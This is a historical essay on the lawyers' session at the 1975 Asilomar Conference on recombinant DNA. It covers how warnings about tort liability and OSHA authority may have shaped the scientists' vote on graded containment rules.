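# The lawyers' session at the 1975 Asilomar Conference and scientists' fear of liability

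## What the conference had to decide and why lawyers were there

The International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules, usually called the Asilomar Conference after its venue, met in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, and four lawyers attended. The scientists came to decide whether a new kind of genetic experiment was safe enough to resume. On the last evening three of the lawyers gave talks, and one warned the scientists that they could be liable if their work hurt anyone. The next morning the scientists voted to resume the work under graded safety rules, and several participants later gave the lawyers much of the credit. Whether the lawyers deserve it depends partly on what the scientists already feared before that evening, and on how much attention the organizers had planned to give legal questions.

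### Recombinant DNA and the moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists in the early 1970s made it with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so pieces cut with it will stick together whatever species they came from. A researcher could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome), put the plasmid into a bacterium, and get more copies of the gene each time the bacterium divided. By 1973 John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had copied toad DNA this way. The method could give researchers many copies of animal genes to study, and it might also turn bacteria into factories for human hormones. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the hormone idea to a Stanford graduate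 student's 1969 proposal.

The first alarm arose because the usual host, the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters and makes human cells in culture look like tumor cells. Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The instructor, Robert Pollack, was appalled that the bacterium might carry a cancer-causing gene out of the laboratory and through the human population, and he telephoned Berg. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked it over with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

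Nobody knew whether the danger was real. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which biologists generally believed could no longer live outside the laboratory, but K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier strains before it died. Habits at the bench did not help. Many of the people entering the field had trained in biochemistry and knew little about handling germs. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes laboratories where researchers handled viruses on open tables and drew up cultures by mouth, with a cotton plug in the pipette for protection. (Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main funder of this research, from 1975 to 1981.)

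The question of who would bear the risk came up early. In January 1973 about 100 biomedical scientists met, also at Asilomar, to review the hazards of tumor viruses, and they found no case in which a known virus had caused human cancer. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the work helped control the disease. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be "people in no sense connected with the experimental work". A lawyer would have recognized those people as possible plaintiffs. Two months later, smallpox virus from a London laboratory infected a visiting technician, who passed it to others outside, and two people died (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). The accident did not involve recombinant DNA, but it showed what could happen if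 a dangerous organism escaped from a laboratory.

In June 1973, at a research meeting in New Hampshire, Boyer described how two plasmids had been joined with EcoRI. The scientists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the meeting's two chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, drafted the letter. The Academy approached Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. The group included David Baltimore, an MIT virologist. In *Session I Keynote*, Baltimore (2022) recalled that the group produced its statement in a single day of meetings, and he called the statement's request "revolutionary".

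The statement appeared in July 1974 with eleven signatures. The signers asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and those that would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. For experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that colleagues weigh their plans carefully. This request, known as the moratorium, relied on persuasion alone in the United States, but it had some effect. Peterson reports that one commercial supplier of restriction enzymes enclosed a printed notice with its shipments, telling buyers that it sold the enzymes on the understanding that they would not use them for the deferred experiments. The signers also called for an international meeting early in 1975 to work out what should happen next.

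### The task and the timetable

Berg chaired the organizing committee for that meeting, the Asilomar Conference. The other members were Baltimore, Maxine Singer, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Sydney Brenner of the British Medical Research Council. In their published *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), they described its purpose mildly, as reviewing scientific progress and discussing "appropriate ways to deal with the potential biohazards". Roger Dworkin, one of the four lawyers, was blunter. He wrote in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that everyone there knew the conference had to debate whether to lift the moratorium and to propose rules for whatever experiments it allowed. That meant making policy for science and proposing it for the public. The federal government was paying for the conference and intended to act on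 the result.

The organizers asked the scientists to decide which experiments could go ahead and under what precautions. They left two questions off the agenda: whether anyone should do this research at all, and whether it could be used in biological weapons. Berg seems to have preferred this narrow focus from the start. According to a journalist's account that Cobb quotes, students at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 argued until midnight about the ethics of Berg's planned experiments, while he would rather have talked about health hazards.

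Baltimore opened the conference on Monday morning by warning that if the participants could not reach a consensus, there was no one else to whom they could turn. This was doubtful, since Congress, federal agencies and the courts could all take up the matter whether or not the scientists agreed. But it reflected the mood of the conference, where Dworkin heard speakers say repeatedly that it was crucial to avoid outside control. On Tuesday Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, objected that one panel's draft rules were in danger of "crystallizing into legislation". Participants were therefore worried about government control at least a day before the lawyers' session, but Dworkin thought the threat of personal liability was news to them.

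Counts of the attendance differ slightly, mostly over the number of journalists. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Peterson counts 153, including 16 journalists and the 4 lawyers. Time's *Doomsday* lists 134 scientists, a handful of lawyers and 18 reporters. Dworkin also counts 134 scientists, or close to 140 with the organizers. He estimates that scientists outnumbered the policy people by about thirty-five to one.

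The timetable was similarly lopsided. In the printed programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the slots that bear on policy are these:

| Time | Item |
|---|---|
| Monday, 1:00 p.m. | Harold Green, "A Public Policy Perspective" |
| Tuesday, 8:30 a.m. | Panel on guidelines for bacterial experiments |
| Tuesday evening | Panel on guidelines for animal virus experiments |
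| Wednesday, 4:30 p.m. | Panel on guidelines for putting DNA from higher organisms into bacteria |
| Wednesday, 7:30 p.m. | The lawyers' session |
| Thursday, 8:30 a.m. to noon | Discussion and adoption of the conference statement |

Scientists made up the three panels on guidelines, and the discussion there was technical. Before the final morning, only Green's short talk and the Wednesday night session covered law and public policy. When someone raised a policy question from the floor between those sessions, Dworkin recalled, the chair ignored it or ruled it out of order and reminded the questioner that the group would discuss such things on Wednesday. Meanwhile, a select group apparently worked late into the night drafting the conference statement. As far as Dworkin knew, its members never asked the lawyers for help.

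Dworkin's account is partisan. His article, published three years after the conference, argues that a meeting of scientists is a poor instrument for governing science. But the programme confirms his account of the slots. The organizers' report also names "ethical and legal concerns" as one of the conference's five subject areas, yet the subject got far less than a fifth of the time. By the time the lawyers spoke, all three panels had presented their proposed rules, and the organizers had one night left to write the statement. It was too late for a lawyer to change the substance of those rules, but the scientists still had to decide how firmly to commit themselves to having rules at all.

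### The four lawyers

On the first morning, Berg said that the 1974 letter had affected the scientific community in ways its signers had not foreseen, and that the organizers had no experience of how to reach a decision like this one. A panel of lawyers would therefore speak on law and public policy on the third day. By this account, the organizers wanted help with an unfamiliar task and did not set out to alarm the scientists. The programme did, however, announce a talk on the "legal liability of investigators and institutions" for injuries arising from the work, so participants could have known from the first day that liability would be discussed.

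Daniel Singer, a Washington lawyer married to Maxine Singer of the organizing committee, put the panel together. He was also vice president of the Institute of Society, Ethics and the Life Sciences (now the Hastings Center), which was founded in 1969 and was one of the first centers for the new field of bioethics. He already had a connection with Berg, who had dined at the Singers' house in 1970 with Leon Kass. Kass soon published a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology, and he and Berg corresponded about their conversation after the dinner.

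Harold Green, who spoke on Monday and joined the panel for questions on Wednesday, was a law professor at George Washington University. Green was also in Singer's law firm and was a trustee of the same institute. Alexander Capron taught law at the University of Pennsylvania. Dworkin taught law at Indiana University, according to the programme and the 1978 article, but the participant list that Fredrickson reprints lists Dworkin in a department of biomedical history at the University of Washington's medical school. A temporary post in Seattle would explain both entries, but that is a guess.

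Singer chose the speakers for the panel, according to Fredrickson, but Berg had the final say over the conference's guest list. In the first footnote of his 1978 article, Dworkin thanked both men for making "his attendance and participation" possible.

Dworkin was amused that the press insisted on calling the four "lawyers". All had legal training, but three were professors, and only Singer practiced law without also teaching it. They were there because they were interested in bioethics or knew the organizers. The conference invited individuals rather than organizations, and none of the four represented laboratory technicians or people living near a laboratory, who were the most likely to bring a claim if something went wrong. Their warning about lawsuits was advice from people who wished the scientists well, though many in the audience did not take it that way.

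### A forecast and an open letter

In his talk on Monday, Green praised the moratorium as a moral precedent and a model for how science should deal with such problems. Scientists then asked harder questions about how responsibility for the risks should be settled and who should set the terms on which experiments went ahead. Green thought government would ultimately determine the policy, though he called it the most imperfect of society's imperfect institutions. This forecast contradicted Baltimore's warning of a few hours earlier, but it does not seem to have disturbed the meeting much, and the scientists returned to discussing plasmids.

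A sharper challenge arrived in writing on Wednesday morning. Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* for the genetic engineering group of Science for the People, an organization of politically radical scientists. They said that decisions of this kind "must not be made without public participation" and that they did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision. In the group's magazine, Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* made the complaint in legal terms, saying that the experimenters had acted as "prosecutor, judge, and jury" of their own experiments.

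The participants could not easily dismiss this as the view of outsiders, because the signers were themselves geneticists and molecular biologists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University. Jonathan Beckwith had led the team that first isolated a gene, and Ethan Signer had taught Janet Mertz. Dworkin says that they boycotted the conference, but the record is more complicated. Berg invited Beckwith, who could not come and suggested a younger member of the group instead. According to Peterson, the organizers refused because they wanted senior scientists rather than delegates of particular organizations. Berg and Baltimore believed that they had also invited Jonathan King of MIT, but King said they had not. Nobody from the group was present to argue for the letter, and the conference never formally discussed it. Scientific talks filled the rest of the morning, and nobody addressed the demand that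 the public have a say until the lawyers took it up at half past seven that evening.

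## What the lawyers told the scientists

The three speakers on Wednesday evening had 20 minutes each, and between them they covered public accountability and legal liability, which are easy to confuse. Public accountability means that those who pay for research and bear its risks have a say in it. Legal liability means that whoever causes harm may have to pay for it. Accountability can apply before anything goes wrong, for example when an agency inspects a laboratory, whereas liability usually applies only after someone gets hurt and sues. A scientist could accept one and reject the other, believing that the public should have no say in choosing experiments but that a careless laboratory should compensate the people it makes ill.

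Daniel Singer and Alexander Capron argued for accountability. Roger Dworkin talked mainly about liability, but he also discussed workplace safety inspections, which are a form of accountability.

### The public's claim to a say

Singer opened by praising the scientists for taking on a public responsibility. According to Fredrickson, who worked from the conference tapes, Singer then reminded them that the benefits and risks of their research were social issues as well as scientific ones, and that the public was paying for the research and would have to have its say. Dworkin remembered it as a general talk on ethics in policymaking and the social responsibility of the scientist.

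The point about payment was a strong one for this audience. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports David Baltimore's estimate that NIH supplied upward of 90 percent of the money for research at the time. But the argument does not apply to a company spending its own money, and the participants included scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle. For them the better argument is that other people would bear the risk. A technician or a family living near the laboratory can catch an infection no matter who paid for the experiment. A biologist may be best able to estimate how likely that is, but the family is as entitled as the biologist to judge whether the risk is worth taking for, say, cheaper insulin.

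Capron was less polite. He said the conference had been like a typical, highly technical scientific meeting ("like Cold Spring Harbor") and called this "counter-phobic behavior", meaning that people deal with a fear by plunging into whatever frightens them. He seems to have meant that scientists who were worried about their experiments had spent three days on the technical details and avoided the policy questions. Dworkin recalled that Capron was the only speaker to criticize the participants for this. The criticism fit the timetable but was a little harsh on the audience, since the organizers had put off policy until that evening and the three panels had already dealt with some of it by proposing rules.

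Capron then surveyed the ways government might control the research. Fredrickson lists his subjects as regulation, rule making and legislation, and the programme had also listed NIH's advisory committee and coordination between countries. In American law, these options differ mainly in whom they bind. A funding agency can attach conditions to its grants, but they bind only the people who take the money. An agency with statutory power can make rules for everyone the statute covers, normally after publishing a draft and inviting comments. Congress or a state legislature can pass a new law that covers both companies and universities.

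Capron ended by saying he hoped he had persuaded the scientists of three things: that some regulation was necessary, that it might restrict their research, and that the public and government bodies would insist on having a say. The idea that government might restrict research was less novel than it may have sounded to molecular biologists. As Peterson notes, by 1970 there were mandatory safety standards for work with radioactive materials, tumor viruses and human subjects. From 1966 any institution with NIH money needed a local board to approve its experiments on patients, and in 1974 the federal government ended all funding for research on fetuses. Capron's last point was a forecast, much like Harold Green's on Monday, so a scientist could think it was correct and still deplore the outcome.

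### Dworkin on lawsuits

Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the recombinant DNA controversy, is quoted by Grace as saying that Dworkin heard about the conference and asked Paul Berg directly for an invitation to speak. On the National Academy of Sciences' programme, Dworkin had 20 minutes to cover the liability of investigators and institutions for "proximate or remote injury", the workplace safety law, informed consent, insurance and indemnity. Fredrickson records that he spoke of negligence, strict liability and proximate cause, and described scenes of courtroom litigation.

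Dworkin thought a legal audience would have found all this elementary, and a first-year law student in 1975 would have known the doctrines. They belong to the law of torts, civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue for damages.

Most claims for accidental injury allege negligence. The injured person has to prove that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, that the defendant failed to take it, and that the failure caused real harm. In a civil court this means showing that each point is more likely than not, which is a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. Reasonable care is the care that a sensible person doing the same work would take. A laboratory could defend itself by showing that it followed the usual practice in its field, but a court did not have to accept this, because a whole profession can be careless. (A federal appeals court had said as much in 1932 about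 tugboat owners who put to sea without radios.)

The molecular biologists were vulnerable on this point because many of them had never learned to handle germs safely. Norton Zinder, one of the signers of the moratorium letter, admitted this in an interview later in 1975, which Peterson quotes. The admission would have helped an injured neighbor's lawyer persuade a jury.

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, only that the activity belongs to a small class of unusually dangerous ones, such as blasting, and that it caused the harm. The American Law Institute's 1938 Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that many judges followed, called such activities "ultrahazardous". It defined them as uncommon activities with a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not remove. No court had decided whether recombinant DNA research met this test. Berger,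 an assistant attorney general of New York, used the same word in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* (1978) for the experiments that NIH banned outright in 1976. For the permitted experiments, a laboratory could reply that good containment did remove the risk. But if good containment works, an escape suggests that somebody was negligent.

In both kinds of case the claimant must also show proximate cause, meaning that the act is connected closely enough to the harm for the actor to be liable. Courts refuse to make a defendant pay for the remote consequences of an accident. In negligence cases they often ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm to someone in the claimant's position. People who work with a new technology can often say that nobody foresaw the danger. The biologists had largely given up this defense, because Maxine Singer and Dieter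 Söll had warned in a published letter in 1973 that some hybrid molecules might prove hazardous to laboratory workers and the public.

Employees injured or made ill by their work came under a separate system, workers' compensation, which every state had by 1975. It pays an employee's medical costs and part of the lost wages. The employee has to show that the injury or disease arose from the job but does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. In exchange, the employee usually cannot sue the employer, and so receives nothing for pain and suffering. Graduate students did much of the laboratory work, and those who did not count as employees might not be covered and could be free to sue the university.

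The other items on Dworkin's list were informed consent, insurance and indemnity. Informed consent might help a laboratory against a claim by a worker who had knowingly accepted the danger, but not against one by a neighbor, who had consented to nothing. Insurance and indemnity determine who pays the damages. Congress had promised in 1957 to cover part of the cost of a nuclear reactor accident, but it had made no such promise to biologists.

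### The Secretary of Labor

According to Fredrickson, the scientists were especially sensitive to Dworkin's remarks about workers' compensation and OSHA. Dworkin suggested, almost in passing, that "final authority" over their safety rules might rest with the Secretary of Labor. The suggestion came up several more times before the discussion ended late that evening.

What the lawyers said was so unwelcome partly because NIH was a lenient regulator. Other scientists judged the applications for its grants and sat on its committees. Berger explains that researchers felt secure as long as regulation stayed with NIH, because its rules were "devised by scientists for scientists". Even the formal guidelines of 1976 carried no penalty except loss of the grant. NIH could not carry out widespread inspections, and as the sponsor of the research it would have found it difficult to police.

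The Labor Department did not sponsor the scientists' research. OSHA's job was to protect workers from unsafe employers, and it regarded a distinguished professor with a laboratory full of technicians as part of management. Its inspectors could arrive without warning and impose fines. Richard Roblin of the organizing committee recalled, in a passage from Krimsky that Grace reprints, that scientists had little awareness of who was responsible for safety at work. The Secretary of Labor was responsible, not the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included NIH.

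Dworkin's remark had some basis in law. The *OSH Act of 1970* allowed the Secretary of Labor to set binding safety standards for private workplaces. According to the US Code chapter on *Occupational Safety and Health*, the Act does not apply to working conditions over which another federal agency exercises statutory authority. But NIH had no safety statute to enforce, and grant conditions probably would not have counted as an exercise of such authority. If NIH and the Labor Department had issued conflicting rules on technicians' safety, a private university would probably have had to follow the Labor Department's.

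Still, "final authority" was an overstatement. The Act protected employees, not people who lived near a laboratory. Its definition of an employer excluded the states, so it did not directly cover state universities. A state that ran its own federally approved inspection program had to include public employees as far as its law allowed. California had run one since 1973, so state inspectors could visit Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In a state without such a program, a public university could ignore OSHA. The Act's fines and inspections did not apply to NIH's own laboratories either, because the federal government was not an "employer" and its agencies ran their own safety programs.

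Federal officials later disagreed about how much the Act could do. Donald Kennedy represented the White House science office on a federal committee that studied the question in the late 1970s. In a talk recorded in the Science History Institute's *Winding Your Way Through DNA* (1992), he said that no existing statute, including OSHA's, gave the government adequate authority over the research. OSHA concluded in *Biotechnology* (1985) that the Act and its existing standards were enough to protect workers in the field. Millar (1985), in *NIOSH testimony on OSHA guidelines on biotechnology to DOL*, objected on behalf of the government's research institute for occupational safety. One of the standards on OSHA's list, covering toxic chemicals in laboratories, was still a draft. The agencies still disagreed in 1985, so the scientists could hardly have known in 1975 how seriously to take the threat.

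### An invented case

Suppose that in the spring of 1975 a technician at a private university in Massachusetts is working with *E. coli* that carries a foreign gene for a toxin. (This case is invented, and the moratorium asked scientists not to do such an experiment.) She draws up a culture by mouth and swallows some of it. A few days later she is seriously ill, and so is a neighbor who ate a meal that she cooked. Under the law of the time, their main options would have been these:

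| Claim | What the claimant must show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Technician against the university, for workers' compensation | She caught the disease through her work, and the danger of catching it was inherent in the job | No payment for pain and suffering |
| Technician against an outside firm, such as the maker of a faulty safety cabinet, in tort | The firm was careless or its product was defective, and this caused the infection | Here she swallowed the culture, so no outsider is to blame |
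| Neighbor against the university, for negligence | Its staff failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the illness | State law capped damages against a charity at $20,000 |
| Neighbor against the head of the laboratory, for negligence | The scientist was personally careless, for example in allowing staff to pipette by mouth | The scientist may be unable to pay |
| Neighbor against the university, under strict liability | The research was abnormally dangerous and caused the illness | No precedent for this kind of research, and the same cap |

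The cap helps explain why a scientist in Massachusetts had reason to worry about personal liability. It protected the charity but not the people who worked for it, so a badly injured neighbor had a good reason to sue the professor as well. The neighbor could also sue the technician if she knew she was infectious and cooked for him anyway. American courts had long allowed claims against people who carelessly spread contagious diseases.

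The neighbor would probably be able to establish proximate cause, because one person infecting another is exactly what the scientists had said they feared. He would find it harder to prove that the laboratory's bacterium made him ill, since many ordinary germs cause the same symptoms. Suppose that ten people in the district normally fall ill this way each month, and that fifteen do so in the month of the accident. Even if the laboratory caused all five extra cases, the chance that it caused his is only one in three, and he needs better than even odds. On these figures alone, there would have to be more than twenty cases that month.

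A recombinant bacterium's DNA can help a plaintiff show where it came from. If his doctor kept a sample, a biologist could extract the plasmid, cut it with the enzyme EcoRI and compare the pieces with those from the laboratory's strain. A match would be very persuasive evidence that the bacterium came from the laboratory, because nobody would expect to find that combination of genes anywhere else. But the plaintiff would need to find a molecular biologist willing to testify against a colleague.

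A cancer claim would be far more difficult. SV40, the virus that had caused the first alarm, had also contaminated some lots of polio vaccine in the 1950s. Fredrickson reports that several million people received contaminated vaccine and that many of those tested had antibodies to the virus. Traces of SV40 in a patient with a tumor would therefore not point to a laboratory. The tumor might also take decades to appear. In some states, including New York, the time limit for suing ran from the date of exposure, so it could expire before the patient knew of the disease. Liability was thus a much better remedy for a sudden infection than for the slow harm many of the scientists feared most.

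OSHA could have acted before the technician swallowed anything. She could have written to the agency and asked for an inspection. OSHA had no standard for recombinant DNA, however. It had issued standards for a group of cancer-causing chemicals, but according to a letter reproduced in OSHA's *Toxic and Hazardous Substances*, a 1974 federal appeals court ruling kept them from applying to laboratories. This left the Act's general duty clause, which requires employers to keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

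It was debatable whether this was a recognized hazard in 1975. The moratorium letter would have been useful evidence that it was. The university could answer that the signers had described a possibility and that nobody had shown serious harm to be likely. Ten years later, Millar still doubted that many of the hazards of biotechnology would count as recognized ones. If the inspector won the argument, OSHA could order the university to stop the practice and fine it up to $1,000 for a serious violation, or up to $10,000 for a willful one. Krimsky quotes John Lear, another chronicler of the controversy, on the scientists' vision of inspectors handing out "jail sentences". Prison was a remote prospect, because the Act allowed it for an unsafe workplace only when an employer willfully broke a specific standard and an employee died as a result.

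The agency did have stronger powers. If workers faced grave danger from a new hazard, the Secretary of Labor could issue an emergency standard that took effect at once. In a case of imminent danger, the Secretary could also ask a federal judge to halt the work. Berg later remembered the lawyers telling James Watson that people could close down Cold Spring Harbor, the laboratory he directed, if anything happened. Such a closure was possible, but it would have required evidence of danger that nobody had in February 1975.

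### Dworkin's advice

Dworkin advised the scientists to "err on the side of overregulating themselves" if they really wished to avoid outside control, but he did not tell them to stop. His advice was sensible as a way to keep the government out, since an agency or legislature has less reason to step in where strict rules already exist. Strict rules are a less certain protection against lawsuits, however. A laboratory that follows them has good evidence that it took reasonable care. But many courts would let an injured person use a defendant's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, so a laboratory that banned pipetting by mouth and then ignored the ban could be worse off before a jury than one that had never written the rule down.

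## Did the session produce the agreement on containment?

Many of the scientists took Dworkin's warning badly. He wrote that they thought he was "glorying in" their liability and that he opposed their research. Some argued back in the question period. *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a Science History Institute podcast, includes an extract from the conference tapes in which Dworkin dismisses an argument from the audience as "very largely beside the point". John Lear wrote, in a passage that Grace reprints in *The Asilomar Conference*, that the questions left no doubt that Dworkin had made the deepest impression of the evening.

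At least one of the organizers seems to have wanted the lawyers to jolt the scientists. Capron told the Science History Institute that around dinnertime on Tuesday, Daniel and Maxine Singer told him privately that the lawyers would need to "shake things up" if the scientists were to take the purpose of the meeting seriously. He was recalling the conversation fifty years later, so the wording may not be exact. But if he is right, then before any lawyer had mentioned liability to the scientists, Maxine Singer, one of the five people who would write the conference statement, had already decided that they needed a push.

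### The vote

The organizing committee spent most of Wednesday night working on the provisional statement. Some drafting had apparently happened on earlier nights too, so parts of the text may predate the lawyers' session. One organizer, quoted by Grace, recalled that they decided not to allow a vote "because we thought we would be voted down". The committee did not formally need a vote, because its task was to report to the National Academy of Sciences whether or not the participants approved.

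The participants received the statement of about 2,500 words at 8:30 on Thursday morning and had until noon to deal with it. Berg hoped to settle things informally, but Brenner forced a vote by asking for reactions to one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus in favor.

After that the meeting became less orderly. According to Fredrickson, people disagreed strongly about how much containment particular experiments needed, and someone shouted that the careful work of his panel had "been prostituted". Dworkin found that speakers proposed amendments too fast for anyone to write them down. People who asked to hear an amendment again were told that time was short and the wording did not have to be perfect, because this was not a "legal" document. This was an odd claim to make the morning after a talk on lawsuits,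 because an injured person's lawyer would have examined the wording closely.

Joshua Lederberg complained that the organizers were railroading the group. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement, and Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. By one count, about four people voted no. Fredrickson names Lederberg, Cohen and James Watson as opponents. Waclaw Szybalski of the University of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris told Fredrickson that they had also voted no, which brings the total to five if their recollections are right.

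The majority vote overstated support for the document. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who thought most of the participants knew too little about dangerous germs, voted yes. He told Fredrickson in 1990 that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so "couldn't be completely negative". Grace quotes his blunter remark that people had voted for the document "in order to meet the deadline and get out".

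On Friday a new NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The organizers revised the text before publishing it in June. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, thought the final report differed "in several significant respects" from the draft he had voted on.

### Where the rules came from

The published statement rests on two principles, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarizes. Researchers should make containment part of the design of an experiment, and they should match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* sets out four levels:

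| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Those with small hazards that scientists could assess accurately | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Those making new organisms that were unlikely to spread, cause worse disease or resist treatment | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray |
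| Moderate | Those with a real chance of making an organism that could cause disease or upset the environment | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room than outside, weakened organisms |
| High | Those whose products could be severely dangerous | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

The scientists called the use of weakened organisms biological containment. A bacterium or virus that could not live outside the laboratory was supposed to do no harm if somebody spilled or swallowed it. Nobody had yet made one that was known to be safe enough, so the new rules meant a longer wait for many moderate-risk experiments. The statement also deferred some experiments altogether, including copying DNA from the most dangerous disease-causing organisms, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that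 could make a harmful product.

Almost all of this was under discussion before the lawyers spoke. On Tuesday morning Richard Novick's panel on bacterial experiments presented a long scheme that sorted experiments into classes. That afternoon Brenner led a session on biological containment, and his enthusiasm spread to others. Cohen compared the talk of safer organisms to waiting for the Messiah, but a group of virus specialists worked late that night and had a design for a safer virus on paper by morning.

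The panel on animal viruses reported later on Tuesday. All but one of its members thought most of the experiments could go ahead under existing National Cancer Institute rules for moderate-risk tumor viruses. Andrew Lewis of NIH disagreed and wanted to wait for weakened organisms as well. A day later the whole panel agreed to require both kinds of containment for putting viral DNA into bacteria. On Wednesday afternoon Donald Brown's panel on DNA from higher organisms proposed three main levels of hazard, with subdivisions, and containment for each.

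*CRISPR as agent* calls the four levels of physical containment the most significant outcome of the meeting. These levels owed very little to the lawyers, who had proposed no laboratory precautions of their own. The organizers had plenty of material from the panels to simplify.

One part of the published statement does resemble what Dworkin had talked about. It makes the head of a laboratory responsible for telling staff about the hazards before an experiment begins, training them, and having their health checked periodically. The resemblance suggests that the session influenced the statement but doesn't prove it, because any experienced microbiologist would have recommended much the same as a lawyer advising an employer in 1975. Lewis had been trying since 1971 to make other laboratories acknowledge the hazards of his viruses before he sent them samples.

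### What the participants remembered

The earliest and best testimony is from several of the drafters, who told Dworkin on Thursday that the legal discussion had had "a major impact on their thinking and on the statement". They had finished the statement a few hours before and knew better than anyone what had gone into it. But Dworkin is the only source for the remark, which he published three years later, and he had an obvious interest in the importance of his own talk. He does not name the drafters or identify any passage that they changed. They may also have said it out of politeness to a guest whom the audience had treated roughly.

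In the same article Dworkin complains that the organizers put off the policy experts until a point where "they could have little impact". The two statements are probably consistent, because the lawyers spoke too late to influence the design of the rules but early enough to frighten the people who would vote on them.

Sheldon Krimsky's 1982 history drew on interviews with participants, the questions asked that evening and attendees' written accounts. In the passage that Grace reprints, Krimsky concludes that personal liability was the social issue that most concerned the scientists. He cites Richard Roblin of the organizing committee, who recalled that many people listened attentively to the part about OSHA. Krimsky then says that the session made some scientists willing to work more cautiously and accept "a modicum of regulation", preferably from NIH. This judgment appears to be Krimsky's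 own, but it comes directly after Roblin's recollections and may rest on them.

Fredrickson, who had the tapes and interviewed eleven participants in 1989 and 1990, judges the session a little differently. He writes that as the scientists listened to the lawyers, they "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" and show the world that they could finish what they had begun. He also writes that the organizers realized their draft had to be definitive. On this account, the lawyers stirred the scientists' pride as well as their fear. This is plausible, but tapes of what people said can't establish what they resolved.

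Berg's recollections are the most recent. In a 2011 interview he called the lawyers' session the "turning point of the meeting". He said that people had begun to think about their personal risks, and that eventually everybody felt they could not leave the next morning without any advice to give. In 2015, in his late eighties, he told Grace that the lawyers and ethicists had been "very, very effective", that some of the scientists had "blanched", and that the talks had changed the outcome dramatically.

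Berg also credited two other things with turning the scientists around. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he wrote that the suggestion to grade experiments by risk, with stricter rules for the riskier ones, turned the debate around. In the 2011 interview in which he praised the lawyers, he also said that Brenner's weakened organisms had "turned people around a lot". He may have meant all three, since grading and weakened organisms gave the scientists a way to restart the work and the lawyers gave them a reason to agree on it quickly. But his accounts don't help much in deciding which mattered most.

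Berg also had a stake in the story because he had chaired the conference and approved the guest list, so praising the lawyers partly meant praising his own planning. By 2015 the conference was famous as a model for handling new technologies, and Grace was asking him what people worried about AI could learn from it, which is a question that encourages people to list what worked.

Historians warn that memory is selective and that people shape it to suit the present, which is a more general reason to prefer the early accounts. Leber (2025) discusses these warnings in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a study of the interviews on recombinant DNA that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began collecting in 1975. Leber's main example of the resulting myths is the later dispute over a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, not the lawyers' session. But the warnings apply even more strongly to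 interviews recorded 36 or 40 years after the conference, when the speakers knew it had become a legend.

### Stricter rules or an easier vote

The lawyers could have made the statement stricter without supplying any of its content. The main evidence that they made it stricter is the drafters' remark to Dworkin. Stanley Falkow, a member of Novick's panel, later complained that the organizers had ignored much of the panel's work and placed the "most stringent prohibitions" on people who worked with microorganisms. His complaint might indicate that the statement was tightened overnight, although he did not blame the lawyers.

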